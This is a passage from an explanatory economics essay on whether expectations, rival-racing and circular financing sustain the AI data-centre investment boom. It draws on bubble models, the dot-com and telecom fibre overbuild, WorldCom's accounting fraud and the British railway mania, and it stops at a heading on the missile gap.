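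The change matters for the claim that expectations alone can sustain the build-out. In the January model, investors' belief passes the test for being self-fulfilling. In the July model, investors who expect an extra return don't get it, however much they build. Their mistake can still lead to an economy that would not otherwise have developed, and a prediction only that AI would transform the economy would be correct.

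Expectations play a smaller role in the July model. They can start a boom and sustain it until it reaches the threshold, but after that it depends on the technology and the saving feedback. The end of a boom is also less arbitrary, because it comes when evidence has gradually reduced optimism, whereas a change of mood alone could end a boom in the January model.

Caballero notes that mistaken investors might have had good reason for optimism about an uncertain technology and then been unlucky. He also described the January version as a "possibility argument" and did not claim that investors' actual behaviour was fully rational. The revision therefore changes what his model can support, not the observed evidence. His evidence on interest rates is also indirect. He cites a study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi which found that yields on long-term US government bonds fell around major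 AI model releases. He interprets this as a response to news about the low rates at the end of the transition, but his model also predicts higher rates during the boom.

### Booms and busts without a mistake

Share prices can also rise and fall sharply while investors learn about a real technology. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) models a new technology that investors first try on a small scale because they do not know how productive it is. If the results are good enough, the whole economy adopts it.

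At first, the technology's failure would hurt only a few small firms, so investors can spread the risk and do not demand much extra return. As adoption becomes more likely, everyone's wealth starts to depend on the technology, and investors require a higher return. Good news can therefore lower the share price. Suppose a share is expected to pay $100 in ten years and investors require 5% a year, which makes it worth $61. If good news raises the expected payment to $120 but investors now require 8%, the share is worth only $56.

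Nobody in the model expects prices to fall, and investors earn a fair return on average across all new technologies. The pattern looks like a bubble in hindsight because historians pick out the few technologies that succeeded, where good news about productivity came first and higher risk followed. The economy adopts a new technology because its trials went well. Unlike in Caballero's model, the share prices of the new firms do not pay for the technology's spread.

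Gutierrez and Ready (2026) cast doubt on this explanation in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*. They found that, with the original paper's baseline numbers, share prices rise and then fall only if the economy must decide on a fixed date whether to adopt the technology. As that date approaches, a little good news can change the decision from never adopting to adopting, which raises the risk abruptly. If firms can adopt whenever they like, the risk builds up gradually and share prices rise all the way to adoption. Pástor and Veronesi had reported that the two cases were very similar, but for the flexible case they showed the ratio of market value to book value, which can fall while share prices are still rising.

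The mechanism also requires prices to fall while profits are still improving. Gutierrez and Ready found no sign of this in the dot-com crash, when the profitability of highly valued Nasdaq companies fell along with their share prices. In the AI boom, profitability and share prices were still rising together in December 2025, when the study's data end.

Uncertainty can also raise prices in another way, described in an earlier paper by Pástor and Veronesi. Suppose a company's profits will grow by either nothing or 20% a year for ten years, with equal probability. Profits will end up either unchanged or 6.2 times as high, for an average of 3.6 times. If investors were certain of 10% growth, they would expect profits to end up only 2.6 times as high. Uncertainty about growth can therefore justify a very high price. The price will fall if growth turns out to be slow, but neither the high price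 nor the fall would be evidence that investors had made a mistake.

### Bubbles that rational investors can hold

A third possibility is that a price exceeds the value of everything the asset will ever pay, and investors know it. In Tirole (1985), *Asset Bubbles and Overlapping Generations*, people save when young and sell their assets to the next generation when old. They can rationally buy an asset that will never pay anything if they are confident that the next generation will buy it from them.

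People will willingly hold the asset only if its price rises as fast as their other savings do. Suppose the bubble starts at $100 in an economy that saves $1,000 a year. If the interest rate is 5% and the economy grows by 3% a year, the bubble would absorb all saving after about 120 years. Nobody could buy it after that, and because people can foresee this, nobody will buy it today either. If the economy grows faster than the interest rate, the bubble shrinks relative to saving and can last forever.

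Economists are still correcting the details. *Comment on 'Asset Bubbles and Overlapping Generations'* (Pham and Toda, 2025) gives a counterexample to Tirole's claim that an economy must have a bubble when an asset's dividends grow more slowly than the population but faster than the interest rate the economy would have without a bubble.

This kind of bubble meets the test for a self-fulfilling belief better than Caballero's later model does, because the price is justified as long as everyone expects it to be. But it does not obviously help pay for a build-out. The money savers spend on the bubble does not go into factories or data centres, and *Asset Bubbles and Endogenous Growth* finds that such bubbles slow growth and harm every generation born after they appear.

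Some real bubbles seem to have had the opposite effect. Farhi and Tirole (2012) point out in *Bubbly Liquidity* that investment was strong during Japan's bubble and the American internet and housing bubbles, and that it fell when the American bubbles burst. In their model, firms that have trouble borrowing can hold bubble assets as a store of ready money. A bubble could fund AI more directly if it formed in the shares of companies that issue new shares to pay for data centres. Rational investors could then fund construction that never earned back its cost, but only while later buyers were willing to take over an ever larger claim.

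### A boom without rivals

Caballero's model has no competing companies. Construction depends on the price of capital in general, so no firm builds to keep up with another, takes another's customers or worries about being late. His model of a boom can therefore explain why a whole economy might build too much or too little, but not why companies would race each other.

Adding rivals could change the result in either direction. The contest for market share that the BIS studied gives companies a reason to overbuild even when investors have no false beliefs, and this overbuilding might take the economy past the threshold sooner. Competition could also lower what each data centre earns, so investors would see disappointing returns and lose confidence sooner. A company with a high share price could outspend a rival whose shares had fallen, even if their technology were equally good.

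The capitalists in Caballero's model also all hold the same belief. Nobody thinks that AI shares are overpriced, so nobody has to decide whether to sell them, bet against them or hold them in the hope that prices will rise further.

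## Why do investors who doubt the boom keep funding it, and what would make them all stop?

Unlike Caballero's model, real markets contain investors who think prices are too high. Many economists have argued that such investors bring prices back down, because anyone who knows a share is overpriced can profit by selling it. *Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) showed why a well-informed investor might keep the share even if she is sure its price will eventually collapse.

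### Why a doubter waits

In their model, a share price rises faster than the value of a safe investment. The company's prospects justify the rise until some unknown date, after which the price keeps climbing because enthusiasts believe in a "new economy". Better-informed investors then notice, one after another, that the price is too high, but none knows whether she is among the first or the last. The enthusiasts can buy only so many shares, so the price collapses once a certain fraction of the informed investors have sold. If too few ever sell, the overvaluation still ends when it reaches some maximum size.

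An informed investor compares what she would earn by staying a little longer with what she might lose in a crash. She should stay as long as

h × β < g − r

where g is the growth rate of the price, r is the safe interest rate, h is the yearly risk of a crash if none has happened yet, and β is the share of the price that a crash would wipe out. When h × β rises above g − r, she should sell everything.

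Suppose the price grows by 25% a year and a safe investment earns 5%. Each extra month in the market then earns about 1.7% of the price, and the investor can tolerate these risks:

| Share of the price that a crash would wipe out | Highest monthly risk of a crash at which staying pays |
|---|---|
| 10% | 16.7% |
| 20% | 8.3% |
| 40% | 4.2% |
| 56% | 3.0% |

The risk of a crash depends on when other informed investors sell. Suppose they notice the overvaluation at a steady rate over six years, and half of them must sell to cause a crash. Suppose also that a fairly priced stock has a 5% chance each year of becoming overvalued relative to the company's prospects. The model then has only one equilibrium, in which each investor sells about 13 months after noticing. The crash comes just over four years after the overvaluation began and cuts the price by 56%. By then, two thirds of the informed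 investors know that the price is too high, but only half have sold.

An investor who has just noticed the overvaluation puts the risk of a crash at 2.3% a month, which is low enough for her to stay. She knows that the overvaluation began before she noticed it, and each month without a crash rules out the earliest remaining start date. As fewer dates remain, the monthly risk rises, and when it reaches 3.0% after 13 months, she sells.

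Uncertainty about timing keeps the price up. If all the informed investors noticed the overvaluation within four years instead of six, the crash would come after 2.4 years and wipe out 38% of the price. If they all knew exactly when the overvaluation began, each would want to sell just before the others. That would push the selling earlier and earlier, so the overvaluation could never grow.

This makes the model different from a bank run or a global game. Only half of the informed investors can sell at the high price, so each wants the others to stay invested until she has sold. Levin (2006) points out, in lecture notes also called *Bubbles and Crashes*, that informed investors benefit from failing to coordinate because their profits come from the enthusiasts who buy their shares.

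In the model, the enthusiasts' mistake creates the overvaluation, and expectations about other investors affect how long it lasts. Because there is only one equilibrium, doubters cannot prolong it just by becoming more confident in one another. The model assumes overvaluation, so it cannot show whether AI shares are overpriced. For simplicity, Abreu and Brunnermeier assumed that all the professionals who have noticed the problem agree that prices are too high. They expected disagreement to make the overvaluation last even longer.

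### News that lets everyone leave at once

Investors who are waiting for one another to sell can react strongly to news that contains almost no information about a company. Abreu and Brunnermeier call such news a synchronising event. Investors react because many of them see the news at the same time and each expects others to sell. A date that everyone knows in advance does not have this effect, since anyone planning to sell on that date would do better to sell just before it.

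A wave of selling that fails to cause a crash temporarily strengthens the boom. In the example, suppose unexpected news prompts everyone who noticed the overvaluation at least six months ago to sell. If they make up at least half of all informed investors, the price crashes. If it does not crash, everyone learns that the overvaluation is less than three and a half years old. Even investors who sold before the news then buy their shares back, because they know it will be some time before enough others are ready to sell.

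A sudden fall in the price can also prompt investors to sell at the same time. Selling after a fall is risky because an investor must pay more to buy back in if the price recovers, so only those who have long known about the overvaluation are confident enough to sell. If there are too few of them, the price rebounds, and another fall soon afterwards may not persuade anyone to sell. The falls in AI shares in autumn 2026 could therefore have brought a crash closer or, if investors took the recovery as a sign that few others were selling, postponed it.

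The model doesn't predict which news investors will treat as a signal. Abreu and Brunnermeier note that American trade figures moved markets in the 1980s, but in the late 1990s investors ignored them and watched Alan Greenspan, the head of the US central bank. Synchronising events are as hard to identify in advance as sunspots, the economic term for events that affect markets only because people expect them to. Unlike sunspots, though, they can only end an overvaluation that already exists and that enough people have noticed.

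### What hedge funds did before March 2000

The dot-com boom provides some evidence that sophisticated investors behave this way. In *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004) studied the stock holdings of 53 hedge fund managers from 1998 to 2000. Hedge funds manage money for wealthy clients and institutions, and they can profit from falling prices by selling borrowed shares (short selling). They were therefore well placed to bet against overvalued stocks.

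Brunnermeier and Nagel focused on the fifth of Nasdaq stocks with the highest prices relative to sales. These stocks quadrupled in about two years and lost more than half of their gains between March and December 2000. In March 2000 they made up 31% of the hedge funds' stock portfolios, compared with 21% of the whole market. The funds had earlier reduced their holdings, but in the third quarter of 1999 they raised them from 16% to 29% of their portfolios. The stocks almost doubled over the next five months.

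Short selling did not cancel out these holdings. The funds' returns moved with technology stocks, as they would if the funds owned more of these stocks than they had sold short. Even funds that specialised in short selling did not target technology stocks until after July 1999.

The timing of the managers' trades suggests they noticed that prices were too high. One quarter before a technology stock's price peaked, hedge funds owned an average of 0.54% of its shares. By the end of the peak quarter they owned 0.40%, and they continued to sell. A portfolio that copied their technology holdings would have beaten similar stocks by about 4.5% in the following quarter, whereas copying their other holdings would have given no clear advantage. The study covers only 12 quarters, so luck may account for some of this success.

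Julian Robertson's Tiger Management, one of the largest fund managers, sold virtually all its technology stocks in 1999. In the last quarter of that year, clients withdrew about 25% of the money in one of its main funds, although Tiger had just doubled the notice period for withdrawals to six months. Robertson announced in March 2000 that he was closing the fund, just as technology stocks began to fall. He had been right about the prices, but many clients had withdrawn their money before the fall began.

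Soros Fund Management raised the technology share of its portfolio from less than 20% to about 60% in the third quarter of 1999 and attracted new money. It suffered losses and withdrawals when prices fell. Abreu and Brunnermeier quote its manager, Stanley Druckenmiller, on why he had not sold sooner: "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth."

The hedge funds in the study owned only about 0.3% of all US shares, so they could not have sustained or ended the boom by themselves. *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?* (2011) looked at a wider group of investors and found that mutual funds and investment advisers put the most money into technology stocks. Institutions sold heavily in March 2000, while individuals bought faster. The paper concludes that this supports Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, with institutions as the informed investors and individuals as the enthusiasts.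 But the same pattern could appear if institutions had believed in the boom until March and then recognised bad news sooner than individuals did.

### The fear of being wrong alone

Tiger's experience suggests that investors may also stay because a professional who avoids an overpriced market can lose her clients before prices fall. Abreu and Brunnermeier note that this penalty can be added to their exit condition. If staying out would cost a fund manager an additional 5% a year in lost business, she would tolerate a monthly crash risk of 3.7% in the example above instead of 3.0%.

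People who invest their own money may also worry about falling behind. "Investors fear being poor when everyone around them is rich," Peter DeMarzo told Stanford GSB's *Research* (2007). The fear has a practical basis, because local house and childcare prices depend partly on how much money the neighbours have.

Suppose a woman can invest $10 in a risky technology that has a one-in-eight chance of returning $72 and otherwise returns nothing. The average payout is $9, so she would lose $1 on average. But if all her neighbours invest and the technology succeeds, house prices in her town will rise. If she hasn't invested, she will be unable to afford a house there, which for her would be as bad as losing $16. So when her neighbours invest, staying out loses her the equivalent of $2 on average, and she does better to invest. If her neighbours stay out, house prices won't rise, and she should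 stay out too. In this example, the belief that others will invest is self-fulfilling.

DeMarzo, Kaniel and Kremer, in *Technological innovation and real investment booms and busts*, found that rational investors can put so much into a risky technology that its expected return becomes negative, because they would rather accept a probable loss than be the only ones to miss a success. This motive should be especially strong for a technology like AI, which might make a large part of society much richer.

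Company managers also have reputations to protect. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that a manager may copy others' investments and ignore what she knows. Suppose two managers each decide, one after the other, whether to build a data centre that earns $1 billion if demand for AI is strong and loses $2 billion if it is weak. Before any research, the chance of strong demand is 60%. Half of all managers are skilled, and their research is right 80% of the time. The other half's research is right 50% of the time, and no manager knows which kind she is.

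The first manager builds, so everyone can tell that his research was favourable. The second manager's research is unfavourable. The two findings cancel out, so she again puts the chance of strong demand at 60%. Building would therefore lose her shareholders $200 million on average. But future employers will judge her by whether she turns out to be right, and she has a 60% chance of that if she builds and 40% if she does not, so she builds.

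*Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2000) showed that this kind of herding can occur even when skilled managers' errors are unrelated, as in the example above. Scharfstein and Stein had thought it required skilled managers to make similar mistakes. Similar mistakes do strengthen the motive to herd, because if skilled managers tend to reach the same conclusion, a manager who disagrees with the first one makes both of them look less skilled. She therefore gains simply by making the same choice.

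Some investors never decide separately whether to invest in AI. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicts that most institutions will hold shares in the large AI companies roughly in proportion to each company's size. An institution that invests this way keeps its shares even if its analysts think the whole sector is overpriced.

### Which AI funding can run

Tiger's clients could demand their money back within months. Most of the money behind AI data centres cannot leave so easily.

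| Source of money | What worried funders can do | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Cash flow from existing businesses | Press managers to spend less | The company keeps the cash and decides how to use it |
| Publicly traded shares | Sell to other investors | The company keeps its cash but raises less from new shares |
| New funding rounds for labs | Decline to take part | The lab must cut its spending or run out of cash |
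| Long-term bonds | Sell to other investors | The company repays no earlier, but new borrowing costs more |
| Private credit funds | Ask the fund for their money back | The fund may have to sell loans and stop making new ones |
| Leases with exit clauses | The tenant can leave | The data centre's owner loses rent but still has to repay its lenders |

Investors who sell shares or long-term bonds affect construction only by making it more expensive for companies to raise new money. That could still matter a great deal, because AI companies raise so much. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report*, reports that AI accounts for nearly half of new investment-grade bonds (those that rating agencies consider relatively safe) and 87% of venture capital funding.

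Private credit funds are much more like banks. They collect money from investors and lend it directly to companies, and some let investors ask for it back before the loans fall due. Suppose a hundred people each put $1 into a fund that holds $10 in cash and $90 in loans, which it can sell quickly only at 80% of their value. If 30 people withdraw, the fund pays them with its cash and sells $25 of loans to raise the other $20. The remaining 70 people are left with $65 of loans, or about 93 cents each. An investor who expects others to withdraw therefore has a reason to withdraw first.

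A fund can protect itself by limiting withdrawals, but according to the BIS, some funds that lend to companies and sell to ordinary savers have responded to growing withdrawal requests by selling assets and returning money when their contracts did not require it. Direct lending funds as a whole have quadrupled their lending to AI and information technology companies in five years, to about 15% of their portfolios. A run on a fund that sells to savers would not force an AI company to repay its loan early, but it might prevent the company from getting another one. Lichtenberg reports that Zhang Tao, a BIS official, has said a correction could unwind "much faster than previous banking crisis episodes".

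The BIS describes developers that build data centres and lease them to hyperscalers on long contracts with exit clauses. A hyperscaler that lost confidence in demand could use the clause to cut its costs, leaving the developer with an empty building and a loan. Building contractors would also be exposed, and the BIS considers their finances comparatively weak. A hyperscaler can therefore look financially secure partly because others have agreed to bear the loss if it leaves.

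AI labs depend on new money in a different way. Anthropic's shareholders cannot demand their money back, but the company has promised to buy far more computing than its current income would cover. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) puts its purchase and lease commitments at $895.4 billion, with another $150–175 billion of estimated computing payments outside that total. The $895.4 billion equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the company aimed to raise about $100 billion in its initial public offering, which would cover about a ninth of the commitments.

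If investors hesitated, Anthropic could still come close to covering its current operating costs from revenue. Its quarterly revenue had risen from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports an operating loss of $567 million, about 3% of revenue. But the commitments become dangerous if revenue stops growing, because the payments are due whether or not customers want the computing.

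Some lenders have avoided depending on Anthropic. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a debt deal of about $36 billion in which a company created for the purpose buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic. Forkast reports that Broadcom, which helps make the chips, backs the safest part of that debt. Those lenders have less reason to worry about Anthropic, but only because Broadcom has taken on part of the risk.

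### Following Amazon's money

Amazon both invests in Anthropic and supplies it, and their relationship is one of the largest examples of circular financing. According to Augment, Amazon had already invested $8 billion in Anthropic when they made a new agreement in April 2026. Amazon paid $5 billion immediately and promised up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met commercial milestones. Anthropic committed to spending more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years.

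Suppose Anthropic spends the first $5 billion entirely on AWS. The money passes through the two companies like this:

1. Amazon exchanges $5 billion in cash for Anthropic shares. It has acquired an asset, so the payment does not reduce its profit.
2. Anthropic pays the $5 billion to AWS for computing. At an average of $10 billion a year, the money lasts six months.
3. AWS records $5 billion of revenue. If the computing costs $3 billion to provide, AWS also records a $2 billion profit.
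4. Amazon now owns $5 billion of Anthropic shares and has used up $3 billion of chips, power and other resources to get them.

If new investors later pay more for Anthropic's shares, Amazon can also record a gain on the shares it owns. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors) quotes Amazon's report of a $12.3 billion gain in one quarter, mainly from its Anthropic stock. The same $5 billion appears as Anthropic's funding and AWS's revenue, and it can help produce an investment gain. Adding these figures together as evidence of demand counts the same money more than once.

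Even if Amazon invests the full $25 billion, Anthropic will have to find at least $75 billion elsewhere to pay for the whole agreement. Some of that will come from people and companies that pay to use Claude, its AI model, and some may come from other investors. AWS's accounts don't show the difference, and Anthropic puts cash from all these sources into one budget, so nobody can tell which source paid for which computers.

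Anthropic's commitment to AWS averages $2.5 billion a quarter, and its third-quarter revenue was almost seven times that. By this measure, Anthropic could pay for the computing without Amazon's money, so Amazon's investment did not create the demand. But Anthropic must also pay its other suppliers, and several of them are investors too. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists investments of up to $5 billion from Microsoft and $10 billion from Nvidia, alongside Anthropic's commitment to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud business. Fortune (2026) names Google as another backer. Anthropic also rents computing from Elon Musk's SpaceX for about $15 billion a year, according to Augment. Working out how much of Anthropic's spending is covered by customers' payments would require its whole budget.

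The same question applies to OpenAI. About 81% of its direct cost of providing services, and nearly half of its $34 billion total costs, went to Microsoft, its main computing supplier and one of its investors, according to capefearadvisors. The BIS adds that companies usually disclose little about the terms of such deals, and that borrowers may have pledged the same asset to more than one lender.

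Suppliers can have good reasons to invest in their customers. A lab gets computing power before it can fully pay for it, and the supplier gets a share of the profits if the lab succeeds. Anthropic says its partnerships help it expand at the pace its customers need. The milestones in Amazon's agreement limit how far the money can circulate without real sales. But they also let Amazon withhold money when Anthropic's business disappoints, which is when Anthropic would need it most.

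Circular financing can make investors' belief in strong demand partly self-fulfilling. When a lab places a large order for computing, investors may take it as a sign of demand and give the lab more money, which helps it pay for the order. This confirms their belief for as long as the funding continues. If investors stopped, outsiders would find out how much computing the lab's customers could pay for by themselves.

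### What hyperscalers can pay for themselves

Hyperscalers depend much less on nervous investors. In the year to September 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together still brought in more cash from their businesses than they spent on capex. As a group, they could have built everything they did that year without borrowing or selling new shares, although they would have had little left for dividends and share buybacks.

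By the third quarter, Alphabet's capex of about $52 billion already exceeded its operating cash flow of about $43 billion. Without savings or outside money, it would have had to cut construction by about a sixth. Outside funders could therefore have slowed its build-out by withholding money, but they could not have stopped it.

This protection weakens as budgets grow. If the four companies' operating cash flow stayed at the level of the year to September, their combined capex could rise by only $62 billion before they had to draw on savings or outside money. Axios reported that Google had already announced plans in June to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out. The cash flow also depends partly on the labs' orders, which could shrink just as borrowing became harder. The hyperscalers' income from advertising, shopping and office software would be less affected, so they could survive a funding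 collapse that ruined smaller data centre companies.

A company might stop building even if it can afford to continue. If managers build partly because they fear being the only ones to cut back and turning out to be wrong, they have less to fear once a respected rival cuts back. One hyperscaler's decision to cancel a large project could therefore prompt other managers, as well as investors, to pull back at the same time, even if the reasons for cancelling had little to do with demand for AI.

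## Did earlier investment races rest on mistaken beliefs about demand or rivals?

American telecoms companies ran a similar race between 1996 and 2002. They borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable for an internet that many of them believed was doubling in size every 100 days. Internet traffic was actually doubling about once a year.

### Doubling every 100 days

The claim had briefly been true. When the World Wide Web spread in 1995 and 1996, traffic on the US internet's long-distance links, or backbones, grew about a hundredfold in two years. An industry association later traced the claim to a February 1997 press release from WorldCom, whose subsidiary UUNET ran one of the largest backbones, according to Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* (2003). The US Department of Commerce repeated the claim in April 1998, relying on data that ended in 1996. *Measurements and Mismeasurements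 and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* (Odlyzko, 2002) quotes UUNET's chief operating officer still making it in September 2000.

Andrew Odlyzko and K. G. Coffman, researchers at AT&T, had already checked the claim and published a much lower figure in 1998. The government had measured backbone traffic until the end of 1994, but after that most companies kept their figures secret, so the two researchers estimated traffic from partial evidence. The middle column below gives the estimates from *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001). The last column shows how much traffic there would have been if it had kept doubling every 100 days after 1996.

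| December | Estimated US backbone traffic, terabytes a month | With doubling every 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 240,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 37 million |

Even without these estimates, anyone could have seen that the claimed growth rate was wrong. Odlyzko calculated in *Internet growth* that if traffic had doubled every three months since 1994, each of the world's 500 million users would have been moving 1.5 million bits a second, day and night, by the end of 2000. Most had modems that could carry at most 28,000 bits a second, and used them for less than an hour a day.

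Part of the confusion was over whether capacity or demand was doubling. Odlyzko (2010), in a message to a mailing list of network engineers, pointed out that UUNET's chief scientist, Mike O'Dell, and its former head, John Sidgmore, had mostly been talking about the capacity of UUNET's own network. O'Dell's slides from May 2000 show that capacity growing about sevenfold a year, or doubling every 130 days. As other people repeated the claim, they came to treat one company's construction programme as evidence of demand across the whole industry.

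### How rivals used the number

Companies used claims of rapid traffic growth to raise money. In late 2000 James Crowe, the head of the network builder Level 3, told financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months and that fibre supply therefore could not meet demand for years. The Wall Street analyst Jack Grubman called companies with a lot of bandwidth "good values at any price".

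The belief that internet traffic was growing tenfold a year also misled companies about their rivals. In a second message to the engineers' list, *off-topic*, Odlyzko described a meeting in late 2000 with the managers of AT&T's internet business, who had been repeating that figure to customers. Their own traffic was growing about fourfold a year, so they thought AT&T was losing more than half of its market share annually. Total traffic was only doubling, so AT&T's share was doubling too. Any company that knew its own growth and believed the industry figure would have concluded that it was falling behind, and all of them could have believed this at once.

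Odlyzko convinced the managers, but many seemed disappointed. The story of lost market share had helped them get money from head office. Experienced engineers at other companies also knew the claim was false but kept quiet, some out of loyalty to colleagues and some to avoid having to justify their expansion plans. Genuity, a smaller backbone company, decided not to correct the claim publicly because people might have suspected it was losing customers.

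It is harder to show how much construction the claim caused. Sidak (2003) argues that WorldCom's rivals relied on it, and cites a consultancy's finding that carriers misallocated a significant part of the $90 billion they invested in long-distance networks. But the AT&T researchers he quotes in support wrote only that unrealistic forecasts seemed to lie behind much of the funding for new technologies, and didn't identify any rival's decision. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, put more weight on changes in technology and regulation, which had made the industry's future very hard to forecast.

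Grubman also claimed that capacity creates its own demand. If he had been right, the forecast might have been self-fulfilling. Coffman and Odlyzko found that when the British academic network JANET doubled the capacity of its link to the United States in May 1998, traffic rose by less than a third. The Swiss academic network tripled the capacity of its link later that year, and after a brief spurt its traffic returned to about its previous growth rate.

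### Five times the cable, five hundred times the capacity

Odlyzko estimates that the amount of long-distance fibre in the United States grew about fivefold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001. Over the same period, engineers learned to send many more colours of light down each fibre, which increased its capacity about 100-fold. Total potential capacity therefore rose about 500-fold, while demand rose only about fourfold.

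Companies also mistakenly applied the internet's growth rate to the whole long-distance network. At the end of 1997, the internet used only 10% of the bandwidth. Telephone calls used 45% and were growing by 10% a year, while private data lines used the other 45% and were growing by 40%. With the internet doubling every year, these rates give a fourfold increase in total demand over four years, the same as Odlyzko's estimate. If the internet had doubled every 100 days, total demand would have grown about 2,500-fold, and even 500 times the capacity would have been too little.

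Most of the excess capacity came from better equipment rather than from laying more fibre. Even if nobody had laid another mile after 1997, the new technology could have raised the capacity of the existing fibre a hundredfold. An investor who forecast demand correctly could still have lost money by underestimating how much more each fibre would soon be able to carry.

By early 2003, only about 10% of the fibres carried any traffic, and those used about 10% of their available channels. The unused capacity was less wasteful than these figures suggest. Laser Focus World explains that it made sense to put spare strands in every cable because digging trenches and buying rights of way cost far more than the fibre. Companies could also add the expensive electronics one channel at a time as demand grew. Digging duplicate trenches was more clearly wasteful. About 40 companies ran internet backbones,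 many along the same routes. Gerena, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, reports that so many companies were digging up the streets of Washington, D.C., that the mayor imposed a moratorium.

### Suppliers that lent to their customers

Equipment makers helped pay for the networks by lending to their customers, much as suppliers now invest in AI labs. Lucent committed $5.7 billion in credit to customers in 2000, and Nortel had $4.1 billion of commitments at the end of that year, according to eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires*.

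When the borrowers failed, the suppliers lost both a customer and a loan. Nortel had extended $150 million in credit to NETtel, which went bankrupt in October 2000. The highest bid for all of NETtel's assets was $21.4 million. Winstar owed Lucent $700 million when it filed for bankruptcy in April 2001 (Treasury & Risk, 2001). Winstar then sued Lucent for $10 billion, claiming that Lucent had caused the bankruptcy by withholding promised credit. Nortel had by then cut its commitments to $2.8 billion, so suppliers were withdrawing credit just as their customers were struggling to borrow elsewhere.

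### Competing with invented profits

WorldCom also lied about how much it paid other companies to carry calls and data over their lines. Sadka (2006), in *The Economic Consequences of Accounting Fraud in Product Markets*, reports that WorldCom cut its stated costs by $500 million in 1999 and $2.8 billion in 2000 by misusing money set aside for future bills. It then recorded about $3.5 billion of ordinary expenses as investments. In 2001 WorldCom reported a gross margin of 58%, compared with 51% at AT&T.

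AT&T's managers tried to work out how WorldCom's costs could be so low. Charles Noski, AT&T's former vice chairman, recalled that they were "constantly dissecting" WorldCom's public information. Michael Armstrong, its former chief executive, said that the comparison with WorldCom led AT&T to cut 20,000 jobs and break up the company. Both men had disappointed their shareholders and had good reason to blame a fraud, but Sadka found some evidence that WorldCom put pressure on the whole industry. Between 1999 and 2001, operating margins fell from 32% to 30% at AT&T and from 30% to 25% at Sprint, while two Canadian telephone companies had no such fall. Sadka argues that a company pretending to have low costs must also charge low prices, or investors will become suspicious.

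False accounts can also lead competitors to build more. Beatty, Liao and Yu (2011), in *The Spillover Effect of Fraudulent Financial Reporting on Peer Firms' Investments*, studied frauds at 35 large American companies. During a fraud, other companies in the industry raised their capital spending by about 20% compared with companies in related industries. Their spending hadn't risen in the year before the fraud began, which makes it less likely that an investment boom caused both the fraud and the spending. But the increase appeared only when the fraud involved revenue. Invented revenue makes a market look bigger. WorldCom mainly hid costs, which made it look more efficient than it was, so the finding may not apply to its fraud.

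WorldCom's accounts are also unlikely to have caused much of the overbuilding, because the boom began in 1997 and most of the false accounting came in 2000 or later. AT&T reportedly responded by shrinking, which fits the contest model, where a company facing a strong rival often does better to spend less. The exaggerated traffic figures are a more plausible cause of the extra fibre, because they came earlier and were about demand.

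Investors had lost faith in telecoms well before WorldCom admitted the fraud in June 2002, but the admission still hurt its competitors. Sidak found that on the next trading day Sprint's shares fell 10.2% and AT&T's 3.3%, after adjusting for the wider market's movement. If investors had mainly expected these competitors to gain WorldCom's customers, the shares should have risen. Lucent's shares fell 19.3%, although some of that drop may have reflected money WorldCom owed its suppliers.

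### A crash while traffic kept doubling

Coffman and Odlyzko date the telecom crash to 2000, when investors realised that the capacity built or under construction far exceeded the traffic. US internet traffic still roughly doubled again in 2001 and grew by about 85% to 100% in 2002. The telecom companies failed because they had borrowed on the expectation of much faster growth.

The correct growth rate had been public for about two years by then, so publishing it was not enough to stop the boom. Once funding dried up, spending fell quickly. Capital investment dropped by half, and telecoms shares worldwide lost about $4 trillion, according to Noam (2006). The industry did not stabilise until 2004.

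The main mistake was overestimating demand, which led to mistakes about rivals, as at AT&T. Lenders also misjudged how long others would keep refinancing companies that had few customers. If total demand had doubled every year after 2001, it would have taken about seven years to catch up with the fibre's potential capacity. The fibre in the ground remained useful, but the electronics at the ends of the cables soon became obsolete as better versions appeared.

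### The British railway mania

Railways in the 1840s were as genuine an innovation as the internet. In 1846, Parliament authorised about 4,500 miles of new line, twice the length of the network two years earlier. Railway investment peaked in 1847 at nearly 7% of national income. That is a far larger share than US telecoms investment reached at its peak, or than AI investment is forecast to reach in 2026.

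Promoters overestimated traffic then too. Odlyzko quotes a witness who described the "traffic takers" that promoters hired to forecast a line's revenue. One went to a country fair, counted the sheep and assumed that as many would travel every day of the year. He doubled or trebled the number to allow for "development" and concluded that sheep alone would earn the line a return of 15%. Established companies also proposed lines to keep competitors out of their territory, so fear of rivals added to the mistake about demand.

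Railway share prices peaked in 1845, but construction continued to grow for two years. Investors had bought shares with a small deposit and promised to pay the rest when the company asked for it. These payments became hard to meet as interest rates rose, and bad harvests and a financial crisis in 1847 made matters worse. By 1850 railway investment had fallen by more than half. Companies never built about a third of the mileage that Parliament had authorised, but the network grew from about 2,000 miles in 1843 to 6,000 in 1850. Most of the new lines stayed in use for generations. The BIS groups the railway boom with the dot-com boom because in both cases a real breakthrough attracted more capital than its returns could justify, and the boom ended in a recession.

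### The missile gap

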